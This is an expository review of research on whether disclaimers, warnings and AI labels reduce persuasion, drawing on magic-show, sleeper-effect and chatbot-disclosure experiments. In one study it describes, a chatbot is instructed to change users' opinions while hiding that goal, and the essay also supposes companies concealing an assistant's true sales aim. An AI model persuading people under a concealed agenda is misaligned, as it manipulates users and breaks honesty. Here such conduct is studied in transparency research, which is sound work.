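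The rises in the table are estimates based on the confidence intervals and test statistics that Kuhn and colleagues report. The residual shares use each group's own earlier score as the baseline, instead of the score of a group that never saw the show.

| What students read | Students | Rise in psychic belief | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71 | 0.32 | 1 |
| General warning: he is a magician | 77 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
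| Specific warning: how he does it | 77 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Students who had read that Cyril was a magician still believed somewhat more in psychic powers after watching him. In the abstract, the researchers call the increase under a warning significant. They acknowledge later in the paper that the increase in the general-warning group alone narrowly missed significance after they corrected for testing three groups (p = 0.054). The increase in the specific-warning group was not significant.

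The explanation did significantly better than no warning, judging by the reported statistics. The general warning fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether naming a trick without explaining it also helps. The interval for the rise under the general warning runs from 0.03 to 0.31 points, which means the warning could have removed almost all of the show's effect or almost none of it.

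Both warnings made the students about one point more inclined to say that Cyril had used ordinary trickery. Only the specific warning significantly reduced their belief that he had used psychic powers, by about 1.2 points compared with no warning. Many students in the general-warning group apparently accepted both explanations.

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the word "magician" was too vague to account for what these students saw. It did not explain how a stranger could know about a woman's dead father, so the idea of a real psychic kept some of its appeal. The warehouse story left the same kind of gap. The specific warning prevented one here because students already knew that the woman might be a confederate, which would explain what they saw.

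Some students may not have believed the booklet. They had just heard a university researcher say that Cyril had passed scientific tests, and then read a page that contradicted the researcher. A student who wasn't sure which to believe had some reason to take the performance seriously. The specific warning may have worked better partly because its details made it more credible. Everyone who received the general warning had to summarise it in their own words, so they had read and understood it, but nobody asked whether they believed it. When Cyril confessed at the end, most of the audience seemed surprised and even shocked, although 154 of the 225 had read that he was a magician. This is only an impression from the room, but it suggests that many had not accepted the warning.

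### Explaining the trick afterwards

In their second experiment, Kuhn and colleagues explained the tricks after the show. The participants were 125 psychology students who knew the study would involve magic and deception. Sixty had read the specific warning and 65 had not read any. As before, those who had read it gave lower ratings when asked whether Cyril had psychic powers, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale.

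All the students then rated their psychic beliefs. Afterward, the experimenter and Cyril revealed that the performance was fake and explained some of the methods, including the confederate. The students gasped and laughed, and their psychic beliefs fell sharply. Among the 78 who answered again a week later, beliefs had not changed significantly from the level just after the explanation.

Kuhn and colleagues did not measure belief before the performance this time, so they can't tell whether the explanation reversed the show's effect or pushed belief below where it started. Students who already knew Cyril's methods changed as much as those who did not, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people who see how easily they can be fooled begin to doubt other paranormal claims. Students may also have wanted to seem less gullible when they answered the same questions right after a public unmasking.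 This is less likely to explain their answers a week later, though some may have remembered their earlier ones.

### The same trick under another name

Lan, Mohr and colleagues (2018), in *Fake science*, tested a more believable pretence. Many stage magicians now claim to use body language instead of spirits. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, a student magician asked a lecturer to hide a coin in one hand, and found it all four times. He said he was using psychology, including tiny facial expressions and muscle movements, but he located the coin with a device. Half of the 90 students had read that he belonged to a magic association, and the other half that he belonged to a psychology association.

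The show made students much more inclined to think he had used these skills (d = 0.86) and somewhat more inclined to think that such skills work in other situations (d = 0.38). Their belief in the underlying principles hardly changed. Whether they thought he represented magicians or psychologists made no significant difference, and both groups favoured the psychological explanation over trickery.

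This disclaimer was weak, because a member of a magic association might know some psychology and nothing in the students' instructions ruled out the explanation he gave on stage. Still, audiences usually get no stronger disclaimer than this. Someone who sees the word "magician" on a theatre poster can't tell from it which of the performer's remarks about psychology are part of the act. The experiment was also small. With about 45 students under each description, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about d = 0.6 or larger.

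Performances of this kind do not always change general beliefs. Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn (2015), in *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation*, showed 91 students a trick in which a candle relit itself above the name of a dead person. Some had read that the performer was a magician and others that he was a psychic. The label affected how they explained the trick. On a seven-point scale, the magician group rated conjuring at 5.9 and psychic powers at 2.1, compared with 5.0 and 2.8 in the psychic group. But belief in the paranormal did not rise in either group, and in fact fell slightly, so the magician label had no persuasive effect on that belief to cancel.

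Lan and colleagues describe later experiments by Lise Lesaffre and others in which the results were nearly reversed. Many students thought a staged séance was real, about equally often whether they had read that the performer was a psychic or a magician. About 30% thought that both psychic powers and trickery could explain it. Yet the students' general belief in the paranormal did not change either.

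The label may have had different effects because one show was more convincing than the other. Most of the students who had read that the candle man was a psychic still thought he was doing a trick, so the word "magician" confirmed what they suspected. The show with the weeping daughter was harder to dismiss as a trick. The results for general belief probably also depend on which questions were asked. The scale in the candle experiment also covered witchcraft, superstition and strange creatures, and watching a man seem to talk to the dead gives nobody a reason to believe in those. Kuhn and colleagues found a rise in belief on the narrower set of items that matched the performance.

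### Naming a pretence and explaining how it works

Explaining a trick can reduce belief in magic, but it does not always do so. Lan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Eugene Subbotsky showed children a spell that seemed to burn and scratch a postage stamp. Most of the older children, who were about nine, had denied beforehand that magic was real, but most accepted it after seeing the trick. They became sceptical again once they learned how it worked. The younger children still believed in magic even though they knew the spell was a trick.

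Explaining the method works for a magic trick because the method accounts for everything the audience saw. Fiction has no equivalent explanation, because people can know exactly how novels and films are made and still be unable to tell which facts in them are wrong.

Warnings about fiction seem to help when they identify the individual errors. *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* reports two experiments in which students read accurate texts about history and watched clips from popular films that contradicted some of the facts in the texts. Before each clip, students received a general warning about inaccuracies, a warning that identified the specific error, or no warning. A week later, the students often recalled the film's version as if it had come from the text, but the specific warning substantially reduced these mistakes. Someone has to know the film's errors before the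 audience sees it to write such a warning.

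## Whether the effect of a disclaimer lasts

A disclaimer may work while someone is reading but wear off before she uses what she read. The user who confided in the Therapist character makes her final decision about the holidays weeks after the chat. By then she may remember what the character said about her sister without thinking of the banner that labeled it fiction.

A message that people discount at first may gain influence later, as they stop associating it with their reason to distrust it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The reason can be a disclaimer or the name of an untrustworthy author.

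### Two forms of the effect

In the absolute form of the sleeper effect, people who distrusted the source of a message become more persuaded over time. In the relative form, they become less persuaded, but more slowly than people who trusted the source.

| Group | Straight after | Six weeks later (absolute form) | Six weeks later (relative form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Message from a trusted source | 60 | 56 | 56 |
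| Message from a distrusted source | 54 | 56 | 53 |
| Residual share | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The residual share here uses the trusted-source group to stand in for people who saw no disclaimer. In the absolute form, distrust no longer makes a difference after six weeks. In the relative form, support falls by 1 point in the distrusted-source group and by 4 points in the trusted-source group, so the difference between them shrinks from 6 points to 3. A disclaimer can therefore lose part of its effect without anyone becoming more persuaded.

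### The search for an absolute effect

Carl Hovland and two colleagues named the sleeper effect in 1949, after finding that an army propaganda film had changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suspected the soldiers had forgotten where the information came from. In 1951, Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this idea with articles on four topics, which they attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources persuaded people more at first, but their advantage shrank over time.

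Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculated how much agreement with the untrustworthy sources rose in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. The increases were d = 0.13 for an article on the future of cinemas, 0.14 for antihistamines, 0.28 for atomic submarines and 0.32 for a steel shortage. None is statistically significant by itself. Because most readers could still name the source, Hovland and Weiss dropped the idea that people forget it and proposed that people stop connecting the source with the message.

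Later researchers often found the relative form and seldom the absolute one. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald tested 656 people and found no rise in persuasion. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues then ran 17 experiments to find out what produces a rise (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988). In the first 16, students read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions within the same session. Persuasion rose slightly when the reason for distrust came after the message (d = 0.065 on the researchers' measure) and did not rise when the reason came before or alongside the message (d = −0.016).

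The last experiment is closer to a real disclaimer. Students read a magazine article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. Some also read an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. The note came before the article for some of them and after it for others. About six weeks later, the researchers tried to telephone all 400 students and reached 294.

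Immediately after reading, students who had seen the note after the article held about the same opinions as students who had never read the article. Few disclaimers cancel a persuasive effect in this way. Six weeks later, however, these students had moved significantly towards the article's position. The article moderately persuaded students who had seen the note first, but their opinions hardly changed over the six weeks. When asked by telephone, only 8.4% of students could recall what was in the note.

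Puzzlingly, the article without any note had lost so much influence after six weeks that a sleeper effect was hardly possible by the researchers' own test. They attribute this to imprecise averages.

Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that a sleeper effect occurs reliably when people pick out a message's important arguments, then learn the reason for distrust, and immediately rate how trustworthy the source is.

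### The average across experiments

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets. Between the first and second measurements, agreement with trusted sources fell by d = 0.21, while agreement with distrusted sources rose by d = 0.08. Opinions rose by the same amount among people who had read no message, so on average distrusted messages became more persuasive only relative to trusted ones. Immediately after reading a message they had reason to distrust, people agreed with it more than those who had not read it (d = 0.19), so distrust only partly cancelled the message's effect even at the start.

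The average combines two very different results, one for notices that come before a message and one for notices that come after it. The table shows how agreement changed over time among people who had a reason to distrust the message.

| Readers and message | Reason came before | Reason came after |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Read it more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic mattered little to them | −0.01 | 0.09 |
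| Topic mattered a lot to them | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Knew little or a moderate amount about it | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Knew a lot about it | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Agreement with the message rose over time by about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who were able and motivated to think about it and who learned the reason to distrust it after reading it. This rise was significantly larger than the rise among people who read nothing, which makes it an absolute sleeper effect.

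The evidence for the figure of 0.26 is narrow, however. Eight of the ten data sets used an article about the four-day working week. In 1978, Charles Gruder and colleagues tested a message about turning at red lights and found no rise. Most of the data also come from American university students, and the typical group had only 27 people.

Explicit disclaimers seemed especially likely to wear off. Agreement rose over time by 0.22 after notices that a message was false, but by only 0.02 when the source was untrustworthy. The disclaimers in this comparison always came after the message, so their timing may explain much of the difference. When people learned only after the message that its source was untrustworthy, agreement rose by 0.09.

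Agreement also rose most where the notice had initially worked best. This makes sense, because a notice's effect can fade only if it reduced the message's influence in the first place. But chance probably exaggerates the pattern. If a group happens to report low agreement on the first measurement, the notice will look effective, and the group will then tend to report higher agreement on the second.

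### Why the order matters

Pratkanis and colleagues treat a message and a notice that gives a reason to distrust it as two opposing messages whose effects fade at different speeds. When the notice comes last, its effect is strong but fades quickly, while the effect of the arguments people have already absorbed fades slowly. When the notice comes first, people argue with the message as they read, and they are more likely to remember it together with the reason to distrust it.

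Research on corrections has led to a similar idea. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) predicts that people who learn early that a source is unreliable will take this into account as they form their understanding of an event. If they learn it after forming that understanding, the paper predicts that the information about the source will stay separate and its effect will fade.

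This complicates the evidence for late notices in the studies by Eisend and colleagues and by van Huijstee and colleagues, because an advantage measured soon after the message may shrink over the following weeks.

A banner at the top of a chat comes before the advice, so its effect may be less likely to wear off in this way. But its initial effect may also be smaller, as the editor's note's was when it came before the article. Sleeper effects were largest when people had a close interest in the topic, as the user who wants advice about her sister does. If the app told her only at the end that the character had made everything up, she might discount the advice that evening but rely on it a month later.

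### Stories whose influence may grow

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found signs that readers discount the claims in fiction less as time passes. The results on timing suggest that the discount should last, because readers of a novel know from the start that it is fiction. The study gave 58 people in Germany a version of the kidnapping story that Rapp and colleagues later used, again with half of its claims false. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated the claims straight after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

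The false claims lowered readers' agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale right after reading and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers also seemed less sure of their answers than the control group at first and about as sure later, although that change was not significant.

Appel and Richter call this an absolute sleeper effect, but their evidence that the effect grew is weaker than it looks. Judging by the standard errors they report, the difference between 0.34 and 0.61 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14). Their significant result comes from comparing false claims with true ones, and agreement on the topics the story got right also rose a little. In addition, the two measurements came from different people.

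The experiment also did not show that readers first discounted the story because it was fiction and later stopped doing so. Nobody read the same text presented as fact, and Appel and Richter acknowledge that they did not test this explanation. They suggest testing it by reminding readers of the story just before the later questions. If the story then had less influence, that would suggest that readers had stopped connecting its claims with their fictional source. They also cite Marsh and colleagues, who found that after a week readers were worse at identifying which facts came from a story.

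Other research gives some support to the idea that fiction's effects can grow. *Our House of Cards*, a paper on political fiction, cites a 2011 study by Jensen and colleagues as further evidence. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message. Stories had a larger effect on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and later, but not on beliefs, the outcome Appel and Richter measured. A lasting advantage also doesn't mean that a story's influence grows, because the effects of both kinds of message may fade.

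### Labels on advertisements and news

Advertising disclosures seem to affect what people know for longer than they affect what people feel. In two experiments with native advertisements on news websites, disclosures made readers more aware of the intent to persuade but did not necessarily make them like the brand less. The effects of the disclosures did not last. In another experiment, 208 people watched a programme containing a product placement. Those who saw a disclosure were still more likely to recognise the placement as advertising two to three weeks later, and this recognition helped them remember the brand.

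*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on false news help briefly but that partisan bias returns with time. The paper also notes that people may see the same article again without its warning, such as when a friend sends it to them. Chatbot advice can spread the same way. A user may repeat a character's theory about her sister to a cousin who never sees the disclaimer.

The explanation of the magician's tricks, by contrast, still seemed to work a week later. Perhaps people retain a new understanding of what they saw better than they retain a reason to distrust it.

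### Repeating the notice

If people stop connecting a message with its disclaimer, a reminder might restore the connection. Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some people of the message's untrustworthy source just before measuring their opinions again. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, agreement fell by d = 0.21 with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

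They also list a 1972 experiment in which Weber named the untrustworthy source either twice or 22 times within a message. After three weeks, the two groups barely differed. After seven weeks, agreement had fallen by 0.76 among people who read the name 22 times and had hardly changed among those who read it twice. The repetition did not make the message less persuasive at the start, so any benefit seems to have come from helping people remember the source.

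Spacing out the repeats may also help. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested inoculation against misleading claims, such as that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Participants saw the misleading claim either immediately or about 10 or 30 days later, and some received the inoculation again on day 10. These boosters made people's resistance last longer.

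Repetition can also make people stop noticing a disclaimer through habituation, the gradual weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. A permanent banner seems likely to cause this, because its words and position never change and nothing happens to a user who ignores it. None of the experiments on repetition tested for habituation. Weber's readers saw the name many times in one text, and the boosters came only once, after 10 days, whereas a daily chatbot user may see the same sentence hundreds of times.

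If that user got used to the banner, she would still know that the character is artificial, but the banner would be less likely to remind her of this when the character tells her something she might otherwise question. Even a fresh, noticeable reminder appears only in the app, and she may make her decision somewhere else. The effect of timed reminders in companion apps therefore depends on whether she reads them and what she remembers after closing the app.

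### Following an AI disclaimer for weeks

Gallegos and colleagues measured support for a policy just after people had read the labelled text, and Spearing and colleagues tested the effect of ChatGPT's notice just after people had read the article. Neither experiment can show whether an AI disclaimer still makes a difference weeks later. Since neither notice had a significant effect at the time, there may have been little effect to fade.

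A follow-up would have to be large. Even on the first day, detecting a 30% reduction in an effect of d = 0.5 takes about 700 people per group. If the message's effect halves within a month and the disclaimer still removes 30% of it, the reduction is only d = 0.075, and detecting it takes about 2,800 people per group. With the same dropout rate as in the study of the four-day week, the researchers would have to start with about 3,800 per group.

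## Telling people that they are talking to an AI, and what it is trying to do

Several experiments have tested whether the standard chatbot notice, "This is AI", makes chatbots less persuasive. In the most direct test, the notice made almost no difference. Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do cut its influence by about half.

### Labels on written arguments

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a short argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the texts. One group was told that the text was "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

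Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Yet support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label (adjusted difference 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Gallegos and colleagues do not report an equivalence test, but this interval makes it unlikely that the label removed more than about a fifth of the text's effect.

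The comparison with the human expert is less clear. Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who believed their label, the gap was 1.82 points and just missed statistical significance, while older participants responded significantly worse to the AI label. An argument may therefore persuade slightly less when it is credited to an AI instead of a human expert. But labelling laws would mostly leave human writing unlabelled, so the comparison with unlabelled text is more relevant to those laws.

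Most readers learned something from the label. In the group that saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Readers noticed the label and believed it, but they still did not discount the message. The word "expert" may be partly responsible, since it makes the source sound credible while disclosing that it is an AI. A plain "This is AI" might lead readers to discount the message slightly more.

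### Conversations with an AI or a supposed human

A chatbot can answer objections, so people might care more about who they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people name a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then tried to change each person's mind over two rounds of discussion. Some people read that they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an "expert".

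Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, whichever description people had read. Giving the AI a more human manner made no significant difference either. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data, favoured the model that left out both the description and the manner by more than 500,000 to 1. This ratio overstates the evidence that the description alone made no difference, because the other model also contained several interactions that added complexity without improving its predictions.

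The word "expert" only implied a human. When the researchers later asked an open question about the conversation, 45% of this group wrote about their partner as a person and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 554 people and conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They told some participants they would be talking to an AI and others that their partner was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with a control group that did not debate the theory, confidence in it fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human label.

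The effect under the AI label was 0.57 times the effect under the human label (7.9 ÷ 13.8). This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to feel less threatened by a machine and argue with it less. Instead, participants thought the supposed human was more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have exaggerated the difference because it removed sceptics from only one group. However, the excluded people had held the conspiracy theory about as confidently as those who stayed.

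Ballot and colleagues suggest two plausible explanations: people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and people had grown warier of language models since the earlier experiment.

Both experiments compared an AI with a supposed human, so they help predict what happens when a chatbot passes for a person. But most people who open a chatbot already know what it is. Measuring how a label affects them requires comparing the same chatbot with and without the label.

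### One chatbot, three disclosures

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) made that comparison and added a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They chose policies on which a similar chatbot had already persuaded people, so that there would be an effect for the disclosures to reduce.

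The chatbot's instructions were to win support with facts and evidence, without mentioning this goal. The instructions were the same for everyone, and the chatbot had no information about which disclosure a person had seen.

1. **No disclosure.** The control group went straight to the chat.
2. **AI label.** A card shown for at least ten seconds carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and explained that the partner was a chatbot and not a person. During the chat, a banner above and below the messages repeated this.
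3. **AI label with purpose and instructions.** The same card added, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, said that it would use facts and expert opinion, quoted its instructions, and revealed that it was supposed to hide its goal. The banner also mentioned the instruction to change people's opinions.

The third card tells people both that they are talking to an AI and what it is trying to do. The percentages below show how much of the persuasive effect remains despite this disclaimer. They measure change from people's own earlier opinions, because there was no comparison group that skipped the conversation.

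| What people saw | People | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 | 1 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 | 1.04 |
| AI label with purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 | 0.50 |

The AI label had no measurable effect. The labelled group's opinions moved 0.06 points more than the control group's, after adjustment for starting opinions and the policy discussed.

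Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had planned an equivalence test with bounds of ±3.7 points (d = 0.15). The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well within those bounds, so the two groups counted as equivalent.

The equivalence bounds of 3.7 points were fairly wide, at 29% of the shift in the control group, so a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence might have counted as equivalent to no label. The interval is more informative than the equivalence result, and suggests that the label removed at most about 2 points, or a sixth of the effect.

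Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who had seen no label, said they had been talking to an AI. Almost a third of the control group remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2), so roughly 30% to 65% of the shift remained. The reduction was about the same whether or not the researchers had expected the chatbot to be less persuasive on a policy.

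### How people resisted, and how far

People who had read the chatbot's instructions resisted it by arguing. They agreed more strongly than people who saw only the AI label that they had looked for flaws and thought of objections, a difference of 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. In the chats, 15.5% used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they did not resist by cutting the conversation short.

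They liked the chatbot less and found it more manipulative, but they were hardly any angrier. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which recognising an attempt to persuade changes how people respond to it. These results do not prove that the arguing protected them, because the researchers asked about it after measuring opinions, and people who had not changed their minds may have been readier to remember objecting.

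The control group also had some sense of the chatbot's aims. Without any disclosure, people gave an average of about 4.6 out of 7 when asked whether they had recognised the attempt to persuade them, compared with about 5.2 among those who had read the instructions. That difference seems small given that the disclosure halved persuasion. Perhaps people otherwise recognise the attempt gradually during the conversation, whereas a disclosure prepares them for the first message.

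About a fifth of the people who saw the full disclosure could not correctly recall it later. In an additional analysis, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that those who did recall it shifted 8.6 points less than they would have with the AI label alone. If they would otherwise have shifted by about 13 points, roughly a third of the chatbot's influence remained even though they knew what it was doing. The estimate assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who failed to recall it.

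Some of the reduction may be in how much change people reported rather than in how much their opinions changed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is instructed to change her opinion may want to show that it failed. This explanation would be less likely if the reduction also appeared in an outcome measured later or in a choice with real consequences.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did measure a choice, and its disclosure left more of the chatbot's influence in place (a residual share of about 0.83). Its participants did not read the chatbot's instructions, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the more detailed disclosure.

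### What the result leaves open

The full disclosure combined the chatbot's goal, its methods, its exact instructions and its orders to hide the goal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which of these mattered.

The secrecy could matter a great deal, because people may have resisted partly because they learned that the campaign had meant to deceive them. A campaign that had to reveal its purpose would have no reason to tell its chatbot to hide it, so the card would no longer include its most damaging line. The rest of the disclosure might then work less well than it did in the experiment.

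Participants were also all seeing the disclosure for the first time, before habituation could weaken its effect. The researchers required at least two rounds of chat, whereas outside an experiment people can close the window at any time. If a disclosure makes people leave, it would reduce a campaign's influence in a way this experiment could not detect.

An intent disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A company can write that its assistant "helps you explore your options" when it has instructed the assistant to sell the most expensive one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. Their results suggest why a campaign might be tempted to lie about its intent. People who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, while the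 AI label alone had neither effect.

### Warnings about the chatbot's politics

Warning people that a chatbot is biased against their side is related to disclosing its intent, since the warning suggests whose interests the chatbot might serve. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans. Each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of that belief in three rounds.

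Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards the other party's views. A stronger version of this warning added true details about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, along with a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has supported politicians on both sides, so the researchers could give Republicans and Democrats opposite warnings without inventing anything.

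Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people saw no warning, by 0.93 with the milder warning and by 0.86 with the stronger one. About 77% of the effect therefore remained with the milder warning and 72% with the stronger one. As in the British experiment, people who read the stronger warning argued more. They also wrote more, which suggests they had not simply stopped paying attention.

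Warnings that make people more guarded do so whether the chatbot is right or wrong, and these warnings led some people to keep a mistaken belief. Among those who had held the belief firmly, 34.4% abandoned it completely when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

### Why people can believe an AI label and ignore it

An AI label can be useless in two ways to someone who has read and believed it. She may already know what it says, as nearly everyone in the British experiment did. Or it may tell her something new that, to her, has no bearing on whether the argument is good, as was apparently the case for many readers of Gallegos and colleagues' texts.

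Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 60% chance of being sound, which is odds of 3 to 2. She then learns that an AI wrote it. Probability theory gives the odds she should now accept:

new odds = old odds × (share of sound arguments that AI writes ÷ share of unsound arguments that AI writes)

If she thinks AI writes 30% of the sound arguments and 30% of the unsound ones, the fraction is 1 and her odds stay the same. If she thinks it writes 30% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones, her odds fall to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. So the label should sway only readers who think AI is more often wrong than whoever else might have written the text. If she knew from the start that she was reading an AI's words, she has already taken that into account in her 60%, and the label should not change it.

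Knowing a chatbot's purpose is different, because it shows how the chatbot selects its facts. If there are ten good facts in favour of a policy and ten against, an adviser who picks five of the twenty at random will pick five favourable ones less than 2% of the time. Someone who hears five favourable facts from a neutral adviser can therefore reasonably conclude that more facts favour the policy than count against it. A campaign's chatbot would present five favourable facts whatever the balance, so hearing them from it is much weaker evidence for the policy.

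She would have reason to discount the chatbot even if everything it told her were true. In the British experiment, an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the disclosure halved the effect of mostly accurate information. That result is not necessarily harmful, because the information was also one-sided, and people who had read the instructions had reason to wonder what the chatbot had left out.

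This reasoning does not show that half was the right amount. True facts about a policy should change people's minds to some extent, so telling people what the AI is trying to do should probably leave some of its persuasive effect in place, but nobody has established how much.

### When an AI label makes people doubt

Many studies have found that AI labels make people trust content less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who had already suspected AI use. It also describes an experiment in which people liked identical paintings less when they thought an AI had made them.

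Disclosure can have these effects without making a message less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but they supported it about as much as the other readers did.

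This is weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems. Everyone read an article, and the researchers measured support only afterwards, so the article may not have persuaded anyone. The label also came after people had read the arguments.

The drop in perceived accuracy may partly reflect unfamiliarity with AI. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how the news media use it. Judging by the reported averages, the label lowered their accuracy ratings by about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 points for the other participants. The study took place in 2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about the technology. If familiarity reduces the drop, the effect may be smaller now, although Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have become warier of AI.

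AI labels have a clearer effect on belief when they appear on images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label hardly affected whether people said they would share or like the post.

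An image usually persuades because it seems to record something that happened. A photograph of a senator in handcuffs is evidence of an arrest, but an AI-generated picture of the same scene is evidence of almost nothing. Readers can judge an argument for paying student athletes by its reasons, whoever wrote it. This may be why the same short AI label reduced belief in images but did not change the persuasive effect of written arguments.

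Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice found that disclosing that an advertisement was made with AI lowered the share of people who clicked on it by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*. People apparently took the label as a sign that the company had made little effort and that its product was poor. This is one of the few results based on what people did, but it concerns advertisements made with AI, so it doesn't show that shoppers would resist a chatbot's recommendation.

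### A label that helped false posts

An AI label could do harm if it made people doubt true claims. In an experiment in China, published in March 2026, 433 people rated the credibility of four true and four false posts about food safety and health. ChatGPT wrote all eight in the style of the social network Weibo. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice saying that the platform had detected AI-generated content.

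The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones. The researchers suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false post that sounds factual more convincing, but also with coldness, which makes an accurate explanation less convincing.

A simpler explanation is that the notice may have made readers less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. In a preliminary test, the researchers had picked true posts that people found fairly credible and false posts that people found rather implausible. True posts would therefore lose credibility and false ones would gain it, even if no one thought that AI is objective.

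Participants also knew that some posts were false, which may have made them search for clues more than they would on their phones. The experiment did not measure persuasion, because participants rated credibility without saying what they had believed beforehand. It is still evidence against the hope that an AI label will prompt people to check what they read, since successful checking would have lowered the credibility of only the false posts.

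### Pooled results

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, used meta-analysis to combine 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation and ways to counter it. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises the Panel's finding that AI labels modestly reduced perceived credibility on average, but that results varied too widely between formats and settings for labels to be reliable on their own.

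Another meta-analysis combined 440 effects on how consumers respond to AI, mostly compared with human experts. On average, they responded less favourably to AI (d = −0.21). The prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new study is likely to fall, ran from −1.20 to 0.78, so an AI label might cause a large penalty in one setting and a large advantage in another. The penalty was smaller in studies from 2020 onwards.

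When researchers measure persuasion instead of liking or trust, the penalty mostly disappears. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI was less effective at changing intentions. The comparison also reflects differences in what the AI and the humans said, so it doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

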